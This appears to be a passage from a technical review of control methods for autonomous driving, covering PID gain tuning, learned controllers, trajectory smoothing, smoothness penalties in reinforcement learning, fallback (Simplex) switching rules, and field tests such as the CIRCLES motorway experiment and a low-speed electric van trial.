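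Other drivers are harder to include in a stability proof because they react to the car. A controller can be stable by itself and still make traffic worse. In the car-following example with a policy response time of 2 s and a tracking time constant of 0.5 s, the follower did not overshoot behind a leader at constant speed. If the leader instead speeds up and slows down in a 6.3-second cycle, the follower's speed varies 12% more than the leader's. In a line of ten such followers, a 1 m/s variation at the front grows to 3 m/s at the back, where the last driver may have to brake hard.

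## Tuning the loop and removing the jerk that remains

A stability proof usually allows a range of gains, some of which give a much rougher ride than others. Many research teams never choose within that range. Liang, Baldivieso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tuning the feedback controller gains is a simple way to improve autonomous driving performance* that teams often reuse gains from earlier papers, although each new network changes what the loop has to follow.

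### A tuning procedure

A policy reacts to the car's motion, so if the car weaves while both the policy and the loop are running, it is hard to tell which of them started it. Tuning is easier if the policy comes in last:

1. Record plans while the policy drives, then have the loop follow them with the network switched off.
2. Set the gains, starting with the proportional one.
3. Add protection against windup.
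4. Limit how fast the commands can change.
5. Switch the policy back on and test again, on routes that played no part in the tuning.

Most plans give positions relative to the car, so the program must first convert them to fixed points on the road. Otherwise the path would move with the car and hide the car's tracking error. A few artificial plans, such as a sudden 2 m/s rise in target speed, also help because faults are easier to recognise when the right response is obvious.

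Delay limits the proportional gain. The speed of the car from the first section follows $dv/dt = u - 0.1v$. If commands take 0.2 s to have any effect, the speed oscillates indefinitely under proportional control alone at a gain of about 7.9. Each oscillation takes 0.8 s, or four times the delay. The overshoot disappears only below a gain of about 1.8. In a simulator or on a test track, an engineer can raise the gain until the speed keeps oscillating, then cut it to a quarter or less.

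The integral gain comes next. With a proportional gain of 0.5 and no delay, an integral gain of 0.09 makes the car overshoot a 2 m/s rise in target speed by 0.11 m/s. At 0.36, the overshoot is 0.51 m/s.

Setting a target 2 m/s above the car's top speed for ten seconds tests the windup protection. Without protection, an integral gain of 0.09 adds 0.09 × 2 × 10 = 1.8 m/s² to the command. If the target then drops, the car would have to exceed the new target by 3.6 m/s for the proportional term to cancel that extra command, so it slows down late.

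A limit on the command's rate of change reduces jerk directly, but it delays large changes the most. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 25 m if it brakes at 8 m/s² immediately, but it needs almost 33 m if a limit of 10 m/s³ makes the braking build up over 0.8 s. Braking therefore needs a much higher limit than throttle, or no limit. The limit also has no effect if the vehicle already responds more slowly than the limit allows. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang and colleagues found that the steering of Bench2Drive's simulated car takes 0.4 s to go from centre to full lock, whatever the command.

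The logs show three common faults:

| Fault | Sign in the log | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | Speed passes a new target, then returns and settles | Integral gain too high, or windup if it happens only after the command has been at its limit |
| Hunting | Speed or steering keeps swinging around a constant target | Proportional gain too high for the delay, or a controller that switches between throttle and brake |
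| Late braking | The target falls well before the brake comes on | Windup, a slow filter or rate limit, or a wide band in which the car coasts |

If the target speed falls late, the fault lies in the plan, and changing the gains won't fix it. The coasting band can also delay braking, which is easy to overlook. Bench2Drive's band runs from 1 to 1.1 times the target speed, so a car that coasts with little drag while its target falls from 15 m/s at 1 m/s² brakes about 1.4 s late.

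### Retuning one speed loop

Liang and colleagues retuned the speed loop of TCP by trial and error and left the steering gains unchanged. TCP, a 2022 system by Wu and colleagues, mixes a network's direct commands with those of PID loops.

| | Original | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional gain | 5 | 11 |
| Integral gain | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Derivative gain | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum throttle | 0.75 | 0.8 |
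| Target speed below which the car brakes (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Driving Score | 73.21 | 77.38 |
| Route completion (%) | 85.63 | 89.36 |
| Infraction factor (1 = no infractions) | 0.855 | 0.866 |

The scores cover 16 CARLA scenarios (four routes in four kinds of weather), each run three times. The paper attributes the improvement to the controller gains, but the throttle and brake limits also changed, so the effect of the gains alone is unknown. The speed loop also supplied only half of the final throttle and brake command, and the network's direct output supplied the other half.

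With the new gain, the proportional term reaches maximum throttle at an error of 0.8/11 = 0.07 m/s, half the previous 0.15 m/s. This makes the loop behave even more like an on-off switch, which fits the researchers' description of the retuned driving as more assertive. They didn't measure jerk, so the higher score may have come with a rougher ride.

About three-quarters of the improvement came from completing more of the routes, and a single scenario could account for that. On a rainy night, the original car stopped at an advertising board in all three runs, while the retuned car got past it. Completing one more scenario out of 16 can add up to 6 points to average route completion, which rose by 3.7. The traffic was random, and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs or mention separate routes for tuning. The paper shows that copied controller gains can be worth revisiting, but the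 four-point improvement may not hold on other routes.

Liang and colleagues attribute most of the crashes to badly planned paths, not to an unstable control loop. Even so, the retuned car avoided some of these crashes, including one with a vehicle at a junction and one with a bicycle. Because the traffic was random, these examples don't prove that the new settings prevented the crashes.

### Training the planner and the controller together

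Wang and colleagues trained their replacement for the PID loop together with the planner, by imitation. Their method, DIVA, works as follows:

1. The planning network outputs a route and a target speed.
2. A control network reads these, along with the planner's internal features and the car's speed and turning rate. It outputs steering and either throttle or brake for the next two seconds.
3. A mathematical model of the car, which includes the delays in its engine, brakes and steering, computes where those commands would take it.
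4. Training compares the computed positions, headings and speeds with the expert's and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference.

The last step needs a differentiable model, one that lets a program calculate how a small change in any command would affect the car's motion. The resulting corrections also reach the planner, at a tenth of their strength. While the car is driving, the control network computes a new set of commands 20 times a second and executes only the first command in each set.

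DIVA learns from the expert's motion because the recordings contain only four commands per second and miss any changes in between. A version that copied the recorded commands matched them more accurately than DIVA did but scored 7.4 points lower in closed-loop tests.

The table compares four combinations on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The model predictive controller includes an observer, which compares the car's measured motion with the model's prediction and estimates what is pushing the car off course.

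| Controller | Planner | Driving Score | Success Rate (%) | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Brake switches per minute | Sideways offset (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PID | trained alone | 83.34 | 67.6 | 16.42 | 42.7 | 0.159 |
| Standard PID | trained jointly | 83.80 | 67.1 | 16.72 | 42.8 | 0.126 |
| Model predictive control with observer | trained alone | 79.59 | 61.2 | 10.92 | 15.8 | 0.220 |
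| Learned controller | trained jointly | 86.73 | 71.7 | 8.86 | 15.4 | 0.100 |

The PID controller scored about the same with both planners, so the gain in score and smoothness came from the learned controller, not from better plans. Most of the gain in Driving Score came from 52 routes that the researchers had chosen because they require precise control. On those routes, with the same planner, the learned controller scored 69.3 and the PID controller 60.1. The 95% interval for the difference is 2.0 to 16.6, which reflects variation between routes but not between training runs. On the other 168 routes, the learned controller scored 92.1 and the PID controller 91.2.

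Tests on the 52 routes also show that the smoothness came from the detailed car model. When a simple geometric model replaced it, the learned controller scored almost as well, but its jerk rose to 16.2 m/s³, about the same as the PID controller's. Blocking the corrections from reaching the planner lowered the score by 3.8 points, which was within the noise. The experiment therefore supports training a controller through an accurate car model more clearly than it supports training the planner together with the controller.

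The comparison probably makes PID control look worse than it is. The PID controller kept the throttle fully open 82% of the time, and the researchers didn't retune it. The simulated car's brakes are also unrealistic. Full braking normally slows the car at 4.8 m/s², but in first gear even light braking can lock the wheels and slow it at 26.5 m/s², far more than is possible on ordinary road tyres. This fault adds jerk when a controller taps the brake at low speed. DIVA's car model includes the fault, so the learned controller could have learned to avoid it.

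The learned controller receives information about the scene as well as the plan, so it can compensate for a poor plan instead of only tracking it. As a result, an engineer who inspects the plan learns less about what the car will do.

### Tests with a mismatched vehicle

Without retraining anything, Wang and colleagues then altered the simulated car's mass, steering response, engine strength, brake strength and tyre friction, added a constant steering bias, and delayed its commands. All controllers used the jointly trained planner. The researchers also added a PID controller that uses the observer to subtract the estimated steering bias from its command and to adjust throttle and brake for unexplained acceleration.

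The observer made the most difference when the steering was biased or weak. Both the PID controller and the learned controller stayed much closer to the path with it. In one left turn with a steering bias of 0.10, the observer found the bias within 0.25 s, while the controllers without it left the lane and hit roadside objects. An ordinary integral term can also cancel a constant bias, but more slowly.

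The PID controller's jerk stayed high even when the observer helped it hold the path about as well as the learned controller. When the researchers delayed the commands, the PID controller with the observer became much worse in both tracking and jerk, but the learned controller remained stable although it had never trained with such delays. The observer could not compensate for changes in friction, which can be detected from speed and turning rate only briefly, while the tyres are sliding.

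Over 16 traffic-free routes, the learned controller had the smallest sideways offset in every condition, but model predictive control had the highest Driving Score in most conditions because it had clean plans to follow. In traffic, where a learned planner supplied noisier plans, model predictive control had the lowest score of the four combinations in the table. The researchers attribute this to its use of the whole two-second route, whose far end is unreliable.

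Another test supports pairing a slow planning network with a PID loop. When the planner updated less often, the PID controller kept running at 20 Hz, using the last plan shifted to the car's new position, and its score barely changed. The learned controller also coped when it kept recomputing commands between plans, but its performance collapsed at five plans per second when it held each command until the next plan.

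### A good loop still follows a bad plan

A tracking loop responds to a wobble in the plan in the same way as to a real change. Suppose the target speed oscillates by ±1 m/s with a period of 2 s. A loop with a time constant of 0.5 s reproduces 54% of the oscillation, with a peak acceleration of 1.7 m/s². Increasing the time constant to 2 s reduces the peak acceleration to 0.5 m/s², but the car then takes 6 s instead of 1.5 s to complete 95% of a real change in speed.

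Kim and Kong (2026), in *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, made the plans steadier without changing the waypoint controller. They smoothed the expert's recorded paths and speeds with five filters, one each for cruising, turning, slowing, avoiding obstacles and recovering, and weighted the filters using cues such as nearby hazards. They trained the network on both the smoothed and original recordings, and it needed no filter when driving.

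| 100 routes of about 300 m in CARLA | Original training | Smoothed recordings | Smoothed, with scene cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving Score | 58.70 | 71.82 | 75.11 |
| Collisions per km | 5.055 | 2.042 | 1.908 |
| Steering jerk | 19.11 | 17.84 | 16.13 |
| Longitudinal jerk | 44.01 | 40.80 | 38.96 |

Collisions fell by 62% but longitudinal jerk fell by only 11%, so smoother commands are unlikely to explain most of the safety gain. The extra training targets may have improved the network's decisions. The scene cues added little. The two smoothed versions had roughly 61 and 57 collisions over about 30 km, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

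Together with the results of Wang and colleagues, this suggests that much of the jerk comes from the controller. Steadier plans with the same controller reduced jerk by 11%, while a better controller with the same planner reduced it by 47%. The two studies used different networks and routes and may define jerk differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

A plan can also be impossible to follow even if it doesn't change between frames. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) counted waypoints that would require too much acceleration, jerk or turning. In VaVAM, a network trained by imitation, 44% of waypoints broke at least one limit, mostly in the middle of the plan. For UniAD the figure was 16%.

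The ECO method smooths a planned path by moving its intermediate points while keeping the car's last few positions and the plan's final waypoint fixed. It needs no training and takes about 21 ms per plan. On 185 scenes in HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real roads, ECO raised VaVAM's score from 18.1 to 31.0 and UniAD's from 26.8 to 32.4. Networks whose plans already respected most of the limits gained less than 3 points.

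Part of the HUGSIM gain comes from comfort, which the score includes. VaVAM's comfort rose from 14 to 97, while the share of runs without a collision rose only from 52 to 54. In a second simulator, AlpaSim, which has no comfort score, ECO raised VaVAM's result from 11.0 to 24.5. Replacing AlpaSim's default nonlinear model predictive controller with a linear one had an even larger effect, raising the score of the unmodified plans to 32.8.

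These controllers all optimise their commands over a short future instead of using a PID loop, and infeasible plans still caused problems. Zhang and colleagues replayed 1,500 pairs of original and corrected plans through HUGSIM's controller, much like the first step of the tuning procedure. The steering hit its rate limit in 20.1% of steps with the original plans and 12.9% with the corrected ones.

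A simple three-point moving average raised VaVAM's score about half as much as ECO did. On 34 of the scenes, VaVAM scored 23.1 unmodified, 27.8 with successive plans averaged, 31.7 with the moving average and 39.6 with ECO. All three methods kept the final waypoint, so none could add a stop that the network hadn't planned.

### What a filter costs

Filtering the commands is simpler than correcting the plan, but it adds delay. At 20 m/s, a car travels 4 m during a lag of 0.2 s. If it brakes at 8 m/s² and would have stopped just short of an obstacle without the lag, it hits the obstacle at 8 m/s, or 29 km/h.

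A filter inside the feedback loop also reduces the maximum gain the loop can use. In the tuning example, a simple filter with a lag of 0.2 s lowers the gain at which the car oscillates indefinitely from 7.9 to about 5.8. Adding a filter to a well-tuned loop may therefore cause hunting and require retuning.

Filtering the target speed avoids this problem because the loop still corrects its own errors without added delay. The filter can also smooth only increases in target speed and pass decreases through immediately, so that it never delays braking. With a jittery plan, the car would then drive below the plan's average target speed, because the filter would dampen the upward jumps but not the downward ones.

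### Training a policy to be smooth

Reinforcement learning can produce smoother commands without a PID loop if training penalises jitter. Ahn and colleagues use a penalty that grows during training, in a method called CATS:

$$L = L_{RL} + \frac{k}{K}\,\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\mu(s)-\mu(s')\right\|^2\right]$$

$L_{RL}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\mu(s)$ is the command in state $s$, and $s'$ is the next state. The penalty's weight rises from zero to $\lambda$ as the number of training steps $k$ approaches the total $K$, so the policy can learn the task before it has to be smooth. On a simulated four-legged robot trained with the SAC algorithm, the total reward was 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start and 4,251 with the gradually increasing penalty.

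Kwak and Hwang instead add a second network output that predicts the next command from the previous state. Their method, ASAP, penalises the difference between the predicted and actual commands, and abrupt changes in the command's trend. ASAP can make training less consistent. On a simulated task of lifting a cube, the standard deviation of the reward doubled, and they think smoothing stopped some training runs from exploring enough.

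*Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (Liang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) introduces DWS, a method that holds each command for three steps. DWS also trains the network to predict reward over those three steps and adds a small penalty for changes in the command. Of the three methods, only DWS was tested on driving.

| Method and simulated task | Roughness of commands or motion, without → with method | Task result, without → with method |
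|---|---|---|
| CATS, one-legged hopping | 1.162 → 0.222 | reward 2,658 → 3,002 |
| CATS, two-legged walking | 1.682 → 0.407 | reward 3,510 → 4,071 |
| ASAP, one-legged hopping | 1.709 → 0.179 | reward 2,902 → 2,691 |
| ASAP, two-legged walking | 1.764 → 0.345 | reward 2,654 → 3,128 |
| DWS, overtaking in CARLA | steering change 0.0068 → 0.0014 | success 0% → 100% |
| DWS, emergency braking in CARLA | jerk 97.5 → 47.9 m/s³ | success 100% → 100% |

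The roughness scores for CATS and ASAP measure high-frequency content in the commands, and both sets of results use PPO. ASAP's drop in reward on the hopping task is small compared with the variation between runs. On a real robot arm, CATS held the hand within 10 cm of a target for one second in 72% of attempts, compared with 8% for ordinary PPO, although both had succeeded every time in simulation. Jittery commands can therefore cause problems on real hardware that don't appear in simulation, and the same may be true of driving.

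In the overtaking test, the car had to pass two vehicles moving at 5 m/s without leaving a narrow lane. The success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 drives per method. If so, the true failure rate with DWS could still be as high as 14%. Every method in this comparison trained with a human who could take over. Holding the commands only partly explains the result, since the execution part of DWS succeeded in 50% of drives by itself, and the three-step reward prediction succeeded in 65% without holding the commands.

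The driving tests also kept some classical control. In overtaking, the policy only steered, and a separate controller handled throttle and brake. In emergency braking, the policy only braked, and a proportional cruise controller set the throttle. The tests show that a learned command can be smooth without its own tracking loop, but they don't show that a learned policy can control the whole car smoothly.

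Holding commands for longer makes them smoother but can hurt performance. In a separate test on managing a fuel-cell truck's power, the operating cost was 157 yuan when commands were held for three steps and 177 yuan when they were held for five. For the emergency-braking car, three steps at 25 Hz last 0.12 s. If a pedestrian steps out just after a decision, the car, moving at 60 km/h, could travel 2 m before it responds, or 3.3 m with five steps.

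## Fallback controllers and tests on real vehicles

Tuning, filtering and smoother training improve the commands a car usually receives, but they don't help when the policy makes a dangerous choice. One remedy, called the Simplex architecture, is to let the policy drive only while a safety check passes, and to switch to a simple, trusted controller when the check fails.

A fallback controller is attractive because engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. They verify only the fallback controller and the check that triggers it, which can both be short programs. The robot in the Real-DRL experiments worked this way. However, the check must trigger the fallback early enough for it to save the car. In CHEQ, the racing method that blends commands by uncertainty, control sometimes returned to the base controller too late.

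### A switching rule from stopping distance

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$. In the worst case, the network is accelerating at $a$ when the check fails, and the car keeps accelerating for the $t$ seconds that the brakes take to act. With braking at $b$ and a safety margin $m$, the car needs a clear distance of

$$d = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v+at)^2}{2b} + m$$

The fallback should take over when the clear distance drops to $d$. At 15 m/s, with an acceleration $a$ of 2 m/s², a delay $t$ of 0.3 s before braking, a braking deceleration $b$ of 6 m/s² and a margin of 2 m, $d$ is 26.9 m. Leaving out the acceleration would make the rule switch 1.6 m too late. On packed snow, where $b$ is closer to 3 m/s², $d$ rises to 47 m, so a rule tuned on a dry road would switch about 20 m too late.

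If the obstacle is a moving car, the rule can subtract that car's stopping distance. A car moving at 15 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 14.1 m to stop, which reduces the required gap to 12.8 m.

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, used a rule based on time to collision in a traffic simulator. The car brakes when the gap divided by the closing speed falls below six seconds. By itself, this rule would let a car follow 1 m behind another at 30 m/s, because the closing speed is zero. They therefore exaggerate the follower's speed, which gives a minimum gap of

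$$h_{min} = 6\left[\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)v + 1 - v_{lead}\right]$$

When both cars travel at 30 m/s, the minimum gap is 30 m. That is too short for the follower's braking in the simulator, which the rule sets at 3 m/s². If the leader braked at 8 m/s², the follower would hit it after 3.5 seconds, moving 17 m/s faster than the leader. The stopping-distance rule would require a gap of 94 m, even with no allowance for delay or a safety margin. This version of the controller did not run in the later road test, where the cars had other safeguards.

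The training reward also penalised the policy whenever the rule overrode it. Without such a penalty, a policy trained with a fallback may learn to rely on it.

### Chattering and smooth handover

A single threshold can make control switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Suppose fog limits the car's view to a constant 26.9 m, so the stopping-distance rule acts as a speed limit of 15 m/s. At that speed the network still commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², while the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². If the check runs every 0.05 s and the car responds instantly, the car passes the check again after one frame of braking. The network then accelerates for three frames until the car fails the check, so the commanded acceleration jumps by 8 m/s² ten times a second.

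Using different thresholds for taking and returning control reduces this switching. If the network gets control back only below 14 m/s, the switches fall from ten a second to three. That is still uncomfortable, so a designer might also require two seconds of safe driving before the network resumes. In fog it would be simpler to cap the network's target speed at 15 m/s, so that the check rarely fails.

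The handover itself can also cause a jump. If the fallback is a PID loop, its integral term has to match what the car is already doing. In the first section's example, the car needs a command of 1 m/s² to hold 10 m/s. A PID loop that takes over at its target speed with an empty integral commands zero, so the car immediately starts to slow. The program can prevent this by setting the integral at the moment of handover to

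$$I = u_{now} - k_p e - k_d\frac{de}{dt}$$

where $u_{now}$ is the last command the car received. The fallback's first command then equals the network's last one. Setting the integral this way also removes any windup from the time when the network was driving.

When control returns to the network, the program can blend the two commands over a second or so. In an emergency, it should switch to the fallback controller immediately. At 15 m/s, blending from 2 m/s² of acceleration to 6 m/s² of braking over one second adds 10 m to the stopping distance, compared with braking immediately.

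### From a car-following hybrid to a motorway

Car-following suits this kind of hybrid because it needs only speed control. *Vehicle Following Hybrid Control Algorithm Based on DRL and PID* (2022) combines a PID controller with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous commands. Hu, Chen and colleagues wanted to make reinforcement learning safer on physical vehicles, where learning by trial and error isn't practical, and to make the PID controller more adaptable. Training included random movements of the car in front. They report that the hybrid followed that car better than either PID or DDPG alone.

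This covers the four arms described earlier, except the filtered policy. The result is a reason to test such hybrids further, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is or how a particular switching or blending rule would behave on a road.

The CIRCLES project tested learned speed control on a much larger scale in November 2022, on Interstate 24 near Nashville. It aimed to reduce stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up without an obvious cause. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a two-layer system. A central planner sends target speeds to the cars over the mobile network, and a controller in each car adjusts or overrides the standard adaptive cruise control.

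The policy that Jang and colleagues used on Nissan Rogue cars chose the cruise control's speed setting and its gap setting, which had three options of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. Nissan's cruise control then operated the throttle and brakes, and a human driver steered. One network chose the settings below 60 mph and another chose them above it.

The policy didn't receive the distance to the car in front, only a flag for whether there was one within about 80 m. The cruise control measured the distance and kept the gap. Leaving this to the cruise control limited what the policy could do, but it kept the standard safety functions in place and let the project equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few that accepted acceleration commands.

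After complaints from drivers, the researchers limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the past second. They then raised any setting below 20 mph to 20 and lowered any above 73 mph to 73. A car averaging 40 mph could therefore get a setting from 25 to 45 mph. At a standstill the setting was always 20 mph, and the cruise control had to keep the car from driving into the one ahead.

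### How training and the test week went

The researchers trained the policy with PPO in a single-lane simulator. The leading car replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24, and simulated human drivers followed the controlled car. The first reward penalised only fuel use and acceleration, and the policy learned to crash, which avoided further penalties. The policy stopped crashing in simulation after the researchers rewarded fuel savings across the whole line of cars and made training count rewards further into the future.

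In a simulated stop-and-go wave with 4% of cars controlled, the deployed policy cut fuel use by 17 to 23%, depending on the planner. Candidate controllers without reinforcement learning cut it by 5 to 15%. In a simulated bottleneck, the deployed policy saved 3%, while the best of those alternatives saved 5%. Each scenario used the recorded trajectory of a single lead car, so the comparison doesn't show that the learned policy is better in general.

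The road test had several technical problems:

| Date in November 2022 | Cars on the road | Problems listed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | More than 80 with standard cruise control, 5 with the policy | Planner sent default values or nothing; cruise control responded late; speed setting went to 59 mph at a full stop |
| Tuesday 15 | 8 with the policy; the main fleet stayed off the road because of bad weather | None |
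| Wednesday 16 | More than 80 with the policy, plus 10 test cars | Planner's server offline for about 10 minutes; some eastbound locations identified as westbound |
| Thursday 17 | More than 80 with the policy, plus 10 test cars | Planner's server slow or unresponsive |
| Friday 18 | 100 with the policy | None |

The lower layer, cruise control, limited the effect of the fault that set a default of 59 mph in a stationary car. The fault only raised the maximum speed, and the gap-keeping function still applied. If the policy's output had gone directly to the throttle, the same fault could have caused a collision. Friday was the only day on which the full fleet ran the policy without a listed fault.

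Not every controlled car used a learned policy. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that one of the 100 cars ran a hand-designed controller and dissipated a stop-and-go wave, so learning was not necessary to smooth traffic in at least that case. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* also refers to various control algorithms in the fleet.

### What the highway data can show

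Cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Because Jang and colleagues could not know how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, they compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less in speed and used less fuel per second than those further back.

Another analysis covered slower traffic during one hour on Friday. The covariance matrix of speed and acceleration had a determinant of 10.23 for traffic within 300 m behind a controlled car, compared with 14.40 for traffic between 300 and 600 m behind. An ellipse representing the spread therefore has about 16% less area for the closer group. This is consistent with the controlled cars damping traffic waves.

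But vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly on average. A slower car generally burns less fuel per second, even if it burns no less per mile, so the fuel result isn't clear evidence of a saving. The controlled cars may also have been in different traffic from the start. The researchers call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists a CO₂ reduction of 12 to 16% for this field test. The 2024 paper gives no such overall figure for the road, and the newer paper's own results are a reason for caution. The researchers reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from 2024 camera data on the same road. For each trip, they calculated a smoother drive that took the same time, assuming full knowledge of the traffic ahead and allowing up to 0.1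 mile of extra gap. The smoother drives reduced CO₂ from passenger cars by 9.8 to 14.1%, depending on the lane.

The CIRCLES team expected to control only 1 to 3% of the traffic. If the 12 to 16% saving applies to all vehicles, controlling those few cars saved about as much fuel as giving every car perfect foresight would have. That seems unlikely, though the two figures come from different years and fuel models. Ji and colleagues also found that the possible saving varied from about 2.5% to 17.5% between days, so comparing Friday's learned policy with Monday's standard cruise control can't separate the controller's effect from ordinary changes in traffic.

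Larger gaps also create safety risks. Ji and colleagues note that in earlier field experiments, other drivers cut into the gaps and impatient drivers followed too closely behind. In their calculations, increasing the gap by only 0.02 mile (32 m) still lowered CO₂ by 6 to 11%, so a controller may not need very large gaps.

The CIRCLES results are modest evidence that cars combining a learned policy with standard cruise control can smooth traffic. They do not show whether the combination drives more predictably than either part, because no car ran the policy without cruise control and the test had no matched comparison with cruise control alone.

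### A van with a 15 km/h limit

Huang and colleagues tested their hybrid, whose tracking bound is in the stability section, on a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, on 23 December 2025. They did not train the policy further, but they had to set new gains for the PID speed loop, which took about ten minutes of tests on a straight road.

A separate safety layer capped the speed at 15 km/h and limited how fast the steering could change. It applied the brakes fully if the policy produced invalid numbers, the camera stopped sending images, or the van left a permitted area. The printed program also brakes if an obstacle comes within a set radius or the van strays too far from its lane.

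This very simple fallback brakes fully with the wheels straight. At 15 km/h it is reasonable, because braking at 6 m/s² stops the van in about 1.4 m. At 50 km/h the van would travel 16 m before stopping, and on a bend with a 100 m radius it would end up 1.3 m off its path, probably across the lane line. A faster vehicle would need a fallback that can steer.

The researchers compared two policies with the same PID loop and safety layer. Both had trained with a reward that compared images with text descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. One also had a reward based on a vision-language model's assessment of hazards such as pedestrians. Neither used a language model while driving. Each policy made 20 attempts at each task:

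| Task | Successes with hazard reward | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 18 | 14 |
| Pass a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Handle a stop sign, sometimes with pedestrians | 15 | 2 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 4 of the 20 runs with the hazard reward and 16 of the 20 without it. This difference is large enough to suggest that the reward mattered, but the difference in car-following could easily be due to chance.

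Even the better policy was far from ready to drive without supervision. Four interventions in 20 runs are consistent with a true intervention rate of 6% to 44%. All runs took place on one day with one van, on simple, slow routes.

The test doesn't show what the PID loop contributed, since both policies used it. In simulation, direct control succeeded on 57% of routes, and the version with the PID loop and steering formula succeeded on 37%. Replacing the simulator's perfect map with one made from camera images lowered this to 27%. The van's higher success rates reflect easier tasks, not an improvement from simulation to road.

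It is also unclear how often the policy itself stopped the van. When the researchers replayed recorded images without moving the van, the better policy's target speed near a stop sign and pedestrian fell only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h. Both values are about twice the speed cap, so that change alone wouldn't have slowed the van. Replaying separate frames isn't the same as driving, and the van did stop before the crosswalk in the road test. But the paper reports only the safety driver's interventions, not the safety layer's, so some successes may have depended on the handwritten braking rule.

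### A whole driving system as the fallback

Commercial driving systems have many more parts than a PID loop. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026) describes the company's Halos safety system as covering the computers used for training, for simulation and in the car. A good safety record for such a system wouldn't show which part was responsible for it.

A company can also run a complete classical driving system beside a learned one, with separate software that chooses between their planned paths. The classical system must then detect objects, predict traffic and plan on its own, which takes far more than a tracking loop. The vehicle may still need a tracking loop to follow the chosen path.

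A selector that chooses between a learned plan and a classical fallback can make driving safer or more dangerous, depending on how often it rejects safe learned plans. Suppose the learned plan is dangerous in 10 of 10,000 situations, and the selector detects 90% of those cases. The classical plan is dangerous in 20% of the situations where the learned plan is dangerous, and in 0.5% of the others. If the selector wrongly rejects 1% of safe learned plans, the combined system chooses a dangerous plan in about 3 of 10,000 situations, compared with 10 for the learned system alone. If it wrongly rejects 20%, the figure rises to about 13, so the car is less safe than it would be without the fallback.

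The calculation also depends on how often both systems fail together. If they use the same cameras and neither detects a pedestrian, having two plans doesn't help.

Measuring the selector's effect would require driving the same routes with the learned system alone, with the classical system alone, and with the selector choosing between them. It would also require recording every disagreement between the two systems and what happened after each switch. None of the road tests described here did this, so they can't show whether choosing between two full systems prevents collisions.

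### Tests from simulation to public road

Because road tests are expensive and mistakes can injure people, each stage should expose the faults that it can find more cheaply or safely than the next one. A reasonable order is:

| Stage | What to test | Result that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | The car's software gives the same outputs as the trained network | An unexplained difference, or a missing input that doesn't trigger the fallback |
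| Simulation | The four arms on unfamiliar routes | More collisions than either part alone, or no benefit over a filtered policy |
| Simulated faults | Late plans, frozen images, poor grip and a heavy load | The fallback takes over too late to stop safely |
| Closed track at low speed | Real brakes, steering and sensors, with a safety driver | The driver has to prevent something that the check should have caught |
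| Public road, policy disconnected | The policy computes commands while a person drives | Commands that would have been dangerous, or frequent false alarms |
| Public road, policy connected | A few supervised cars, then more | An unexplained intervention, or a fault that the earlier stages should have found |

Before their test drives, Jang and colleagues compared the outputs of the car's software with those of the original network. The drives still exposed a problem with the software that determined the car's direction of travel. It used changes in GPS position, and in stationary traffic measurement noise sometimes made the car appear to go backwards. They eventually switched to comparing the last ten positions with a map of the road. Replaying GPS recordings from a traffic jam might have revealed the problem earlier.

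Fault tests should cover the network connection as well as the car. CIRCLES had planner failures on three of its five days, and simulating an unresponsive server could have shown how the cars would react. The safe response depends on the situation. For example, holding the last target speed may be harmless for a second but not for ten minutes.

On the track, each increase in speed needs new tests because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², the van needs 1.4 m to stop from 15 km/h and 5.8 m from 30 km/h, excluding the distance it travels during any delay before braking. A fallback that worked at one speed may therefore fail at twice that speed, even if the policy has not changed.

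A short track test can justify only a cautious move to the next stage. By the bound given earlier, 60 independent runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of about 5%, which is far too high for unsupervised driving. If someone retrains the policy or changes the PID gains or switching rule, the count of runs has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.
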